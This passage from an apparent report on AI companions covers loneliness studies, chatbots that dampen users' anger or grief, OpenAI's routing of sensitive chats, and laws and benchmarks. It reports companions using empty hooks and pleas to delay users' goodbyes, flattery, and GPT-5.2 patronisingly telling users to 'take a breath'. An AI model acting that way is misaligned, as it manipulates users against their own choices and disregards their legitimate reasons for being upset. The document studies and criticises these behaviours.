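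The cognitive scientist Molly Crockett objects that such contests are unfair to humans, because they make people behave like bots by typing replies to strangers. She thinks a frightened patient wants care from people who are part of their life. Li's trial gives this objection some experimental support, since Sam also scored higher on expressed empathy than the humans it was compared with but did not make anyone less lonely. High ratings for empathy are therefore poor evidence that a chatbot will relieve loneliness for long. But Crockett's objection doesn't help patients who have no such people in their lives, and Bloom's argument is based on their situation.

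The evidence about isolated people is limited, and some of it concerns older technology. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone received an Amazon Echo, a speaker with the Alexa voice assistant. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and more so among those whose device had a screen. One participant used his to video-call his niece, so at least some of the benefit may have come from contact with relatives rather than from Alexa.

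Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the change the chatbot caused, because people in De Freitas and colleagues' study became less lonely just from answering questions every day. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's trial, told UBC that students have many other opportunities to socialise, and that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

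By contrast, PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that in a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, people with small social networks who turned to companions had poor wellbeing. This is a correlation, and people with few friends often have poor wellbeing anyway. Still, it is a reason not to assume that companions work best for people who have nobody else. A trial among housebound older people, comparing a companion with regular phone calls from a volunteer and with no extra contact, would be more useful than another study of students.

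Bloom's exception also depends on someone judging that a person can't act on her loneliness, and that judgement is easy to get wrong. The man with the Echo might have seemed a clear case because he lived alone, had never married and was losing some of his memory. But he had a niece who was glad to hear from him, and he needed a device that would call her and someone to show him how to use it. A short-staffed care home would find it cheaper to give him an AI companion and decide that visits would no longer help him.

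## Dampening anger, grief and distress

Anger and grief are unpleasant but, like loneliness, can be useful. Anger can alert someone to a wrong, and grief can keep her aware of what she has lost. An AI dampens such a feeling when it makes the feeling less intense, by whatever means and whether or not the user wants it to. Critics sometimes call this emotional suppression, but people use that phrase for at least four things. Only some of them resemble expressive suppression, in which a person hides a feeling she still has.

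| What happens | Example | Relation to expressive suppression |
|---|---|---|
| The AI calms a feeling the user wants calmed | A man asks ChatGPT to help him settle down before a medical scan | None, if his fear subsides |
| The AI calms a feeling the user did not ask to have calmed | A tenant asks angrily how to get her deposit back, and the reply begins by telling her to breathe | Possible, if she rewrites her message politely and is just as angry |
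| The AI treats the feeling as a symptom, so its reason goes unheard | A patient says the nurses ignored her pain all night, and the chatbot offers a relaxation exercise and a helpline | Little, since she may go on showing her anger to no effect |
| The user keeps a feeling from other people, having already told a machine | A man tells a companion every night that his marriage is making him miserable, and tells his wife nothing | Close, if he is still miserable and hides it from her |

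Many users want to be calmed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who wrote that GPT-4o "brings me comfort and calms me down". If the distress really passes, the user isn't hiding it, so "suppression" is the wrong word.

An AI that calms someone without being asked often also ignores her reasons for being upset, but it can do either without the other. An assistant could tell the tenant to breathe and then explain how to recover her deposit, which would irritate her but still help. It could also give the patient a relaxation exercise she asked for and never ask about the nurses. The patient would have more to complain about than the tenant, even though she got what she requested.

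In *From Regulation to Support*, Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of technology meant to change people's emotions in health and care settings. They criticise designs that try to "fix" a feeling, for example by offering breathing exercises to eliminate anger, because a sick person's anger may be an appropriate response to her situation. Twelve of the studies aimed to reduce negative feelings, and all twelve reported promising results, though some also found side effects. One device reduced anxiety by slowly stroking the wearer, but in competitive settings this felt like being consoled, which reinforced people's sense that they were weak.

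Evidence that people keep feelings from each other after telling a machine comes mainly from interviews. Vecchione (2025), in *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, describes one person who confided in a chatbot to avoid being a "burden" to loved ones and another who did not want to be "the friend who's always complaining." Both were already reluctant to confide in people, so without the chatbot they might have told nobody. Confiding in an AI can also lead to a human conversation. Huang and colleagues found Reddit users who used an assistant to rehearse difficult conversations, as the unhappy husband might do before speaking to his wife.

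### How ER-EDF answers an angry worker

The spoken-dialogue framework *ER-EDF* shows how developers can build dampening into a system. If a worker says in a furious voice, "They've taken three hours off my pay again, and when I asked about it the manager laughed," the framework handles the remark in three stages.

1. **Identification.** A model trained to recognise emotion in speech labels the recording "anger". A fixed table converts the label into two properties, valence (whether the feeling is pleasant) and arousal (how intense it is). Anger becomes "negative, high", and so does fear.
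2. **Selection.** A rule chooses a strategy from those two properties. For every negative, high-arousal state, it chooses "de-escalation and grounding".
3. **Implementation.** A language model that can process audio receives the recording, some of the earlier conversation and the chosen strategy, and composes a reply of one or two short sentences.

Under this rule, the choice of strategy doesn't depend on why the worker is angry, so a person shouting because a waiter forgot part of his order would get the same strategy.

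The language model does have access to her words, however, and its instructions are to acknowledge the concrete concern and, where appropriate, suggest a manageable next step. It might reply, "That's not right, especially if it keeps happening. Have you kept a record of your hours?" But the stated purpose of the next step is to help the conversation proceed "with less tension". A reply such as "I can hear how upset you are, so let's slow down" would serve that purpose equally well without mentioning the missing pay. The paper also includes a shorter version of the instructions, in which the only guidance for this kind of state is to de-escalate.

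The worker's tone of voice affects the model's instructions more than it should, since her employer has taken the same three hours however she sounds. If she described the missing hours in a flat, sad voice, the table would show low arousal and the rule would select "validation and gentle encouragement". The model would then be told to leave space for her concern and avoid dismissing it. The emotion label may also be wrong, since one of the emotion recognisers used in the experiments was right only about 54% of the time on a test with seven possible emotions.

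Six reviewers compared ER-EDF's replies with those of the same language models given only a general request for empathy, and they preferred ER-EDF's about 80% of the time. However, the voices belonged to actors, some in scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, and the reviewers judged how empathetic each reply was. The experiment shows that these replies appeal to bystanders, but not that they calm an angry person or make her feel heard.

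ER-EDF is a research system, and a commercial assistant does not necessarily contain such a table. The paper also proposes replacing the system's fixed rules with a module that would consider the speaker's goals and her reactions to earlier replies. That would help the worker, because the module would take the goal of getting paid into account.

### "Take a breath" and the GPT-5.2 complaints

ChatGPT's GPT-5.2 Instant model developed a similar reputation for calming people unnecessarily. Entrepreneur reported that users complained on Reddit of feeling "infantilized" when the model assumed they were panicking and they only wanted information. They objected to being told to "take a breath" or "stop spiraling". When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, it acknowledged that the older model could seem overbearing and make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions".

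The company's example about dating in San Francisco shows what had annoyed people. The user had not suggested that anything was wrong with them, but GPT-5.2 opened with "you're not broken" and later added that none of its explanations made them "unlovable". Reassurance like this can introduce the worry it is supposed to relieve. GPT-5.3 began by saying that many people struggle with dating in the city. It still told the user near the end that this was "Not a personal failure", so the new model reassures people less insistently but has not stopped.

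Users made two complaints that call for different remedies. Those who were never upset need the assistant to stop guessing at their feelings, while those who were upset may want a better response than being told to calm down, which one Reddit user said never works.

OpenAI gave examples of the change in tone but no figures, so it is hard to say how common the problem was. People who found "take a breath" soothing also had less reason to post about it. Still, the episode shows that a company can reduce unwanted attempts to calm users without giving up crisis support.

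### Sending sensitive conversations to other models

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI had already announced a more drastic measure than a change of tone. It would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

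OpenAI had serious reasons for this. It admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a newspaper article by a mother whose 29-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT had not encouraged her suicide, but it had not told anyone she was in danger, as a therapist would have been obliged to do. Routing alone would not have solved that problem, because a more careful model does not necessarily alert anyone either.

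By late September the system covered much more than acute distress, and The Decoder pointed out that this went far beyond the original announcement. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It would switch one message at a time, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. A user mourning her father might get a different model for one reply and the usual one for the next.

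Paying customers objected to being switched to another model and to the secrecy around it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they could not turn the system off or easily tell when it had acted. One called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), an analysis of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, treats complaints about routing and other safety interventions as a separate theme from grief over losing the model. OpenAI could have met the objection to secrecy by labelling each rerouted reply, without making anyone less safe.

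OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also had clinicians compare replies to difficult conversations, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the kind of problem. Although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, this is reasonable evidence that someone in a crisis was safer with the newer model.

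The same figures explain why so many people who were not in a crisis could notice the caution. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million weekly users, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so roughly seven out of eight flags would be wrong. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. The effect on wrongly flagged users depends largely on how the system responds. An unneeded helpline number takes a few seconds to read, but a reply that treats a user's bereavement as an emergency may stop her talking about it.

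Some users may have mistaken the caution of OpenAI's later models for coldness. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models on 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and scored 2,100 replies. The models were equally empathetic, but they differed in how they balanced caution with engagement and how early they detected a crisis. The newest model tested was the small GPT-5-mini, and the models that handled rerouted messages may have behaved differently.

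*Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI later began sending distressed messages from users of its faster models to GPT-5 Instant, so that those users would get help more quickly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a safety update focused on suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The update gave ChatGPT short notes on worrying things a user had said in earlier conversations, with the aim of responding to real danger "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". In OpenAI's tests, safe responses to the hardest cases increased, and users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. This suggests that an assistant can be more careful in a crisis without becoming more soothing in other conversations.

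### Suppression, reappraisal and venting

Psychologists have compared many of the techniques an assistant could use to help an angry user, though without chatbots. *Dealing with Feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons. Changing how people interpreted a situation altered their emotions by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, while acting on the emotional response itself, for example by suppressing it, altered them by 0.16.

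Calming the body works fairly well for anger in particular. Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) analysed 154 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Anger Management Activities*. Activities that lower arousal, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by about 0.6 standard deviations, while activities that raise it, such as jogging, had no effect on average. "Take a breath" is therefore sound advice, but its weakness in a chat is that the AI companion gives it before responding to the complaint.

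The case for venting is much weaker. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, Bushman (2002) had students write an essay and then gave them insulting comments on it, supposedly from another participant. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and some sat quietly. Those who thought about the insult ended up angriest and later blasted their critic with the most noise, while those who sat quietly were the least aggressive. Typing to a chatbot is not much like hitting a punching bag, but an angry user can also dwell on the person who angered her while she types, and an AI that agrees with every accusation may keep her doing so.

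In *The Social Costs of Emotional Suppression*, Srivastava, Tamir and colleagues (2009) followed students through the move to college. Those who habitually hid their emotions later had less support from others, felt less close to people and were less satisfied with their social lives. An unhappy husband who confides only in his AI companion may also lose support and closeness, since his wife cannot respond to unhappiness she does not know about.

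However, occasional suppression is a useful skill. In *The Importance of Being Flexible*, Bonanno, Papa and colleagues (2004) tested New York students soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Students who were good at both showing and hiding their feelings on request were less distressed about 18 months later. An assistant can help someone stay composed in one difficult meeting without teaching her to hide her feelings from everybody.

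Even reappraisal, usually the healthier strategy, can be the wrong choice. *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation* (Troy, Shallcross and Mauss, 2013) studied people who had recently been through a stressful event. People who were good at reappraisal were less depressed if the stress was beyond their control, but more depressed if they could have done something about it. This is a correlation, but it makes sense. If the worker persuades herself that the payroll office is merely disorganised, she will feel better but still won't have been paid.

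*AI as Your Ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that venting to an AI reduced intense negative feelings such as anger and fear more than writing in a journal did, but it did not make people feel less lonely or better supported. *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten mourners who had used chatbots, some as listeners and some as simulations of the person who had died. Some of the mourners found it easier to socialise because they no longer worried about wearing out their friends with their grief.

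These findings are weak evidence that AI leaves people emotionally suppressed. The venting experiment measured only short-term relief, and ten interviews cannot establish what the chatbots caused. The mourners' account is also ambiguous. A widow who finds parties easier now that she talks to a chatbot about her grief may be recovering, or she may have stopped telling her friends how she is. To find out which, researchers would have to follow people for months and ask their friends as well.

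### Anger and grief that fit their object

A feeling can be worth keeping even if it does the person no good. In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2018) argues that critics who call anger counterproductive fail to address whether it is apt, meaning that it responds in proportion to a real wrong. Anger at an injustice is a way of appreciating how bad it is, much as delight is a way of appreciating something beautiful. Someone who knows that her employer has robbed her and feels nothing seems to be missing part of the situation.

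Srinivasan adds that victims of injustice often have to choose between feeling the anger their situation deserves and staying calm enough to improve it. She calls this an affective injustice, a wrong done to people in their emotional lives. Archer and Mills (2019), in *Anger, Affective Injustice, and Emotion Regulation*, connect the idea to Gross's model. A victim told to calm down can distract herself from the wrong or reinterpret it, but then she loses sight of it. If she hides her anger instead, she suffers the harmful effects of suppression. An assistant that tells millions of people to calm down could put many of them in this position.

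In *The Case for Rage*, Myisha Cherry (2021) distinguishes several kinds of anger at racism by their targets and aims. She defends what she calls Lordean rage, after the writer Audre Lorde, which is directed at racism and gives people energy to change it. She does not defend rage that seeks to destroy people. The distinction seems to apply to other wrongs too. If it does, an AI would need to find out what a user is angry about and what she wants to do with her anger before deciding whether to reduce it.

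Grief can fit its object too. Dan Moller (2007) argues in *Love and Death* that there is something regrettable about how quickly most people recover from losing a husband or wife, because their grasp of what the loss means fades with their grief. Few people would want a friend to be miserable for this reason, but Moller's argument explains why a widow might refuse a pill that would end her grief overnight, or resent a chatbot that tried to cheer her up the day after the funeral.

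The main reply is that a fitting emotion can still make someone act badly. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that anger usually includes a wish to make the wrongdoer suffer, and that this suffering would not undo the wrong. Intense emotions also distort judgement in different directions. Lerner and Keltner found in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001) that fearful people were pessimistic about risks while angry people were optimistic. An angry worker may therefore underestimate the danger of confronting her manager, and a frightened one may overestimate the danger of complaining. Calming down might help both, but they then need different advice. ER-EDF puts anger and fear in the same category, which makes this difference easy to overlook.

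When someone's life is at risk, calming them matters more than whether their emotion is fitting. Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001) interviewed 153 young survivors of nearly lethal suicide attempts for *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* and found that about a quarter had acted within five minutes of deciding to. Helping someone in that state get through the next half hour may be enough to save their life, and it would be perverse to preserve their despair because they had good reason to be sad.

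Srinivasan can accept all of this, because she does not claim that people should always act on apt anger or even always feel it. The two sides disagree more about what a person is still owed after being calmed than about whether to calm them.

### Panic, stolen wages and a simulation of the dead

Calming a user is most justified when the user is panicking. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model gently tells him that nothing outside him can take or insert thoughts, leads him through naming things he can see and touch, and suggests people he could contact. It then asks what frightens him most. His fear does not fit his situation, so calming him takes away nothing valuable, and the final question still gives him a chance to explain.

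Justified fear may also need calming. A woman hiding in her bathroom from a violent partner is right to be afraid, and slower breathing could help her think. But an assistant that only helped her breathe would fail her badly, because she also needs help getting to safety.

The worker whose employer has cheated her of wages has more reason to object to being calmed. If the assistant soothes her until she lets the matter go, the employer benefits most. The assistant has only her word for what happened, but it can say that if she worked those hours, the company owes her the money. It can then help her compare her payslips with her own records and find out where to complain. If she is about to storm into the manager's office and might lose her job for it, the assistant should warn her, because she may also want to keep the job.

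An assistant could also partly spare her the choice that Srinivasan describes. Employers tend to take a calm letter more seriously than a furious one, and she would have to hide her anger to write a calm one herself. If the assistant drafts the letter, she can stay angry and still send something the payroll office will read. It would still be unfair that she has to sound calm to be paid, but doing so would take her less effort.

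Simulations of the dead are the hardest case. In *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), the journalist Jason Fagone describes Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian man whose fiancée had died eight years earlier. Barbeau gave a website called Project December some of her old messages and a description of her, and it produced a chatbot that wrote somewhat like her. He knew he was talking to a program, and he still found comfort in it.

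The argument from fitting grief does not show that this is always wrong. Mourners have long reread letters and talked to photographs, and *The Dual Process Model of Coping with Bereavement* (Stroebe and Schut, 1999) describes healthy grieving as moving back and forth between facing the loss and taking a break from it. A conversation with a simulation could do either. Barbeau might use it to say things he had never managed to say, which would mean facing his fiancée's death. A recent widow might use it every evening to ask her husband about his day, and its replies would soothe her by making it seem that he was still there.

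A simulation that answers "I'm always here" therefore dampens the widow's grief in a more troubling way than a friend's hug does, because it obscures the death she is grieving. It might do better to talk about the past and admit, when she asks, that her husband is dead. The product's design also matters. Project December gave each simulation a limited lifespan, so Barbeau knew that the conversation would end. A company that sold the widow a monthly subscription would earn more if the conversation never ended.

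## Laws, product rules and tests

Most laws on AI companions require labels and crisis procedures, or protect only children. One way to compare them is by how each would apply to a single message. Suppose a woman tells her companion that she is going to bed, and it replies, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", although it has nothing to tell her. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a curiosity hook like this kept people talking longer than any other reply.

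| Rule | Status | Whom it protects | Would it catch the hook? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | Users of companion chatbots | No |
| New York's notice law | In force | Users of AI companions | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Everyone | Not a single hook |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Consumers | Possibly |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft of December 2025 | Users in China | Probably |
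| California's SB 1119 | Signed, with most duties starting in July 2027 | Under-18s | Arguably |
| New York's ban on unsafe features | Signed, starting on 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | Depends on the wording |

### Telling users that a companion is not human

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Most people who download Replika know it is a chatbot, so this duty may seldom apply. New York's *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a company to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The company must do this at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours.

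Neither law affects the hook. The woman knows she is talking to software, and a notice saying so would not explain why the software has just delayed her.

Critics of such notices object that users already know they are talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores replies that people who know this still begin to treat the AI as human, and that a reminder interrupts the process. He is right that knowing doesn't prevent attachment, but that also makes it doubtful that reminders will. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery worked just as well on people who knew it came from an AI. Many users would also see only the opening notice, because the reminders come three hours apart and Character.AI users often spend up to two hours a day on the app.

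A notice about the company's methods might do more, since recognising a manipulative intention seems to weaken the pull of curiosity.

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against manipulative strategies for maximising engagement, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. That clause might have protected adults from such strategies, but the final law does not contain it.

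### Manipulation under European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
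4. The result is significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to be.

The hook could meet the first three conditions. It is arguably deceptive to promise something to say when there is nothing, and the woman stays up when she had meant to go to bed. But losing a minute and a half of sleep is not significant harm. Under the Act's introductory recitals, harm can accumulate, so a companion that kept a depressed user awake night after night might break the law. A regulator would have to show that the messages caused the harm, which is difficult if the user was already sleeping badly.

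Article 5 also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. It does not list loneliness, although lonely users may find it hardest to leave an AI companion.

EU consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act because it does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers practices likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise take. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. On that reading, the hook is easier to challenge as an unfair commercial practice than as a prohibited AI practice.

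On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new act would turn the directive's substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty specific duties. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban dark patterns, with fines of up to 6% of a company's global turnover. One such pattern is a false claim that a product has almost sold out. The empty hook is similar because it also invents something that the user will miss if she leaves.

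A ban written for shops and buttons is less certain to work for conversation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal needs clearer wording in places, and they leave open how well it would protect consumers who deal with AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the text may change.

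### Emotional dependence

Shi and colleagues criticise SB 243 for treating each conversation separately. A user's preference for confiding in AI can grow over a month in which no single reply breaks a rule. Shi and colleagues also want the law to say explicitly that it covers assistants. SB 243 exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It probably still covers ChatGPT, but a company could dispute that.

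In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would bar companies from designing them with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and step in when someone showed signs of dependence. Services offering emotional companionship would also have to provide an easy way to exit, and could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave.

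The last requirement fits the hook better than anything in the American or European laws. A regulator would only have to show that the user said she was leaving and the companion delayed her, without proving harm or deciding whether the message was manipulative. A company could reply that one more sentence doesn't obstruct the user, since she can still close the app, but that defence would be weaker if the companion did it every night.

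The duty to detect dependence reduces users' privacy, because a company has to analyse their most private conversations and keep some record of the result. A company can follow a rule about goodbyes without such monitoring.

### Children and teenagers

California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, a companion must by default keep no memory of a child's past conversations, send no push notifications, and limit the child to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to feel emotion, expressing romantic interest, flattering a child excessively or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

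If the user in the example were fifteen, the most relevant clause would be the one against "discouraging the child from taking breaks". It clearly covers a plea such as "Please don't leave". Whether it covers the hook is arguable, since the hook delays a break without objecting to one. Even if it does, a single hook would not prove a violation, because the law requires reasonable measures rather than perfect results. The law also bans dark patterns, but only in the design of the safety features and parental controls it requires.

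The girl could not sue over a lost half hour either, because a child can claim for emotional harm only if it amounts to serious distress. Public prosecutors, however, can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But the law's text gives companies two options when a threat is credible and imminent. They must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. The crisis-line option matters for a child who is afraid of her parents.

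The law may also leave a gap in protections for minors during the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and the duties that replace them start in July. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so the old duties may end six months before the new ones begin.

New York's law is stricter and takes effect sooner, on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, which includes most assistants. It forbids a dozen "unsafe" features for minors, including emotional appeals, flattery, and any suggestion that the AI is human, is alive or has human emotions. Penalties are up to $25,000 per violation.

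The plea breaks several of these rules, but the hook breaks them only in some versions. "I took a selfie today", one of the hooks in the farewell audit, implies that the companion has a body. "One more thing" does not, and the law's clause on engagement applies only when engagement overrides the product's safety guardrails.

The law also forbids much harmless behavior. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, says in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several categories are broad or undefined, making it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". An assistant may not give a minor its "personal opinions", even when asked. If a pupil asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, the assistant's answer might break the law, depending on how it is phrased. The Business Council,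 a business group, objected to an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that such definitions would in effect shut minors out of useful tools.

New York's limit on memory is a more serious problem. It forbids an AI to use anything a minor told it about her health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a girl tells an assistant on Monday that she has been hurting herself, the assistant may not use this on Tuesday, even if she asks a question that is worrying only because of what she said on Monday. OpenAI created its safety notes to carry such warnings from one conversation to the next. California's limit on memory exempts information needed for a child's safety. New York's text has no such exception, though the attorney general can write further rules.

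Both laws affect adults too. In California, a company that does not determine its users' ages must give everyone most of the protections for children. In New York, a company must check that users are adults before offering them a companion with opinions or feelings. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that does not require government identification.

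Some legislators want to keep children away from AI companions altogether. In 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have withheld from children any companion that could foreseeably cause certain harms. He objected that the bill could amount to a ban (California Assembly, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. According to ABC News, Congress has done little to regulate AI so far.

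### Regulators and lawsuits

Existing law can also apply to misleading messages. Chen and Hiniker point to a case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against the dating company Match, which had promoted subscriptions by telling people that someone liked them. Match is now under a permanent order restricting deceptive advertising. A companion's claim that it has something to say resembles a dating site's claim that it has found an admirer. The resemblance would be closest if the user had to pay to hear what the companion had to say, as when one interviewee's arguments with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages.

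In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders for a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law. The study could still reveal internal tests showing whether a company kept an emotional tactic because it prolonged conversations, which outsiders cannot learn from chat logs.

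After issuing an order against Replika in 2023, Italy's data protection authority fined the app's maker €5 million in 2025 for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and for failing to check users' ages. The decision concerned privacy and did not rule on whether Replika manipulates its users.

In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that its characters had drawn him into a harmful attachment. According to *CompanionBench*, hers was one of five suits over harm to young people that reached a settlement in principle in January 2026. A settlement means that no court decides whether the companion's design contributed to the harm.

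Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025. In US Senate testimony quoted by Shi and colleagues, the family said ChatGPT had presented itself as knowing Adam better than his brother did. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. SB 1119 addresses this kind of message with a clause against claiming to understand a child through "a special or unique relationship". In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. If they succeed, general consumer protection law might protect adults whom the new companion laws don't cover.

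### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running, and user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

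De Freitas put the app's active users at 28 million, so the winning bid is little more than a dollar per user. The buyer gets conversations that may include sexual fantasies, affairs and suicidal thoughts. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data when a company's privacy policy forbids it, but many policies allow a transfer to a new owner. Users must now decide whether to trust the new owner with their secrets, and they may lose a character they are attached to if they delete their accounts.

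### What companies promise

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it judges success by whether users get what they came for, not by time spent. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its models. In its statement on sensitive conversations, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people.

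OpenAI reported in the same statement that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. But OpenAI defined what counted as a good reply and used automated grading. The tests also assessed only the model's replies, so they do not show that users became less reliant.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the model should behave, says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It also says that if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while helping them find other sources of support. In a 2025 study of its users' conversations, Anthropic found that Claude resisted what people wanted in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, and that people sounded slightly more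 positive by the end. Both results are hard to interpret, because a flattering assistant would also seldom resist and would cheer people up.

Companion makers have published less. A Replika spokesperson told *Wired* in 2025 that the app's companions let users log off easily and encourage breaks, but the farewell audit found manipulative replies to 31% of goodbyes on the app. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025. A promise about goodbyes would be easy to check. After each update, companies could publish the share of farewells that their companions resist.

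### What benchmarks measure

*CompanionBench* compares how well 28 AI systems provide companionship. Its developers created 500 imaginary users, with histories and worries based on real conversations, and trained a model to play them. Each system talked to every user for 20 turns in Chinese and again in English. Three of the systems also scored the transcripts on ten abilities, such as recognising emotion, tolerating uncertainty and challenging the user tactfully. AI judges tend to favour models from their own company, so the developers adjusted the rankings statistically to reduce this bias.

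Simulated users also decide how much to reveal. One, a woman who is frightened about getting married, at first says only that she is terrified. If the AI remarks that marrying must feel like handing over control of her life, she confirms it and says more. If it gives a reply that sounds warmer but doesn't respond to her fear, calling her "sweetheart", telling her the fear is normal and predicting that the couple will be happy, she withdraws because she dreads being told that she is overthinking.

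Most systems recognised and accepted users' feelings fairly well, but were worse at helping users regulate those feelings and at disagreeing with users. Empty encouragement and forced cheerfulness were among the most frequent faults in almost every system. Three models built for role-play came near the bottom, while the top three in the English ranking, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, scored too closely to separate. By this measure, a general assistant may be a better companion than a product designed for companionship.

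The benchmark uses simulated users and has no human counsellors for comparison. It also counts a user's disclosure as a success if the AI has earned it. That makes sense for a single conversation, but someone who reveals more to an AI each week may be confiding less in friends. A system could therefore score highly and still encourage the shift that worries Shi and colleagues.

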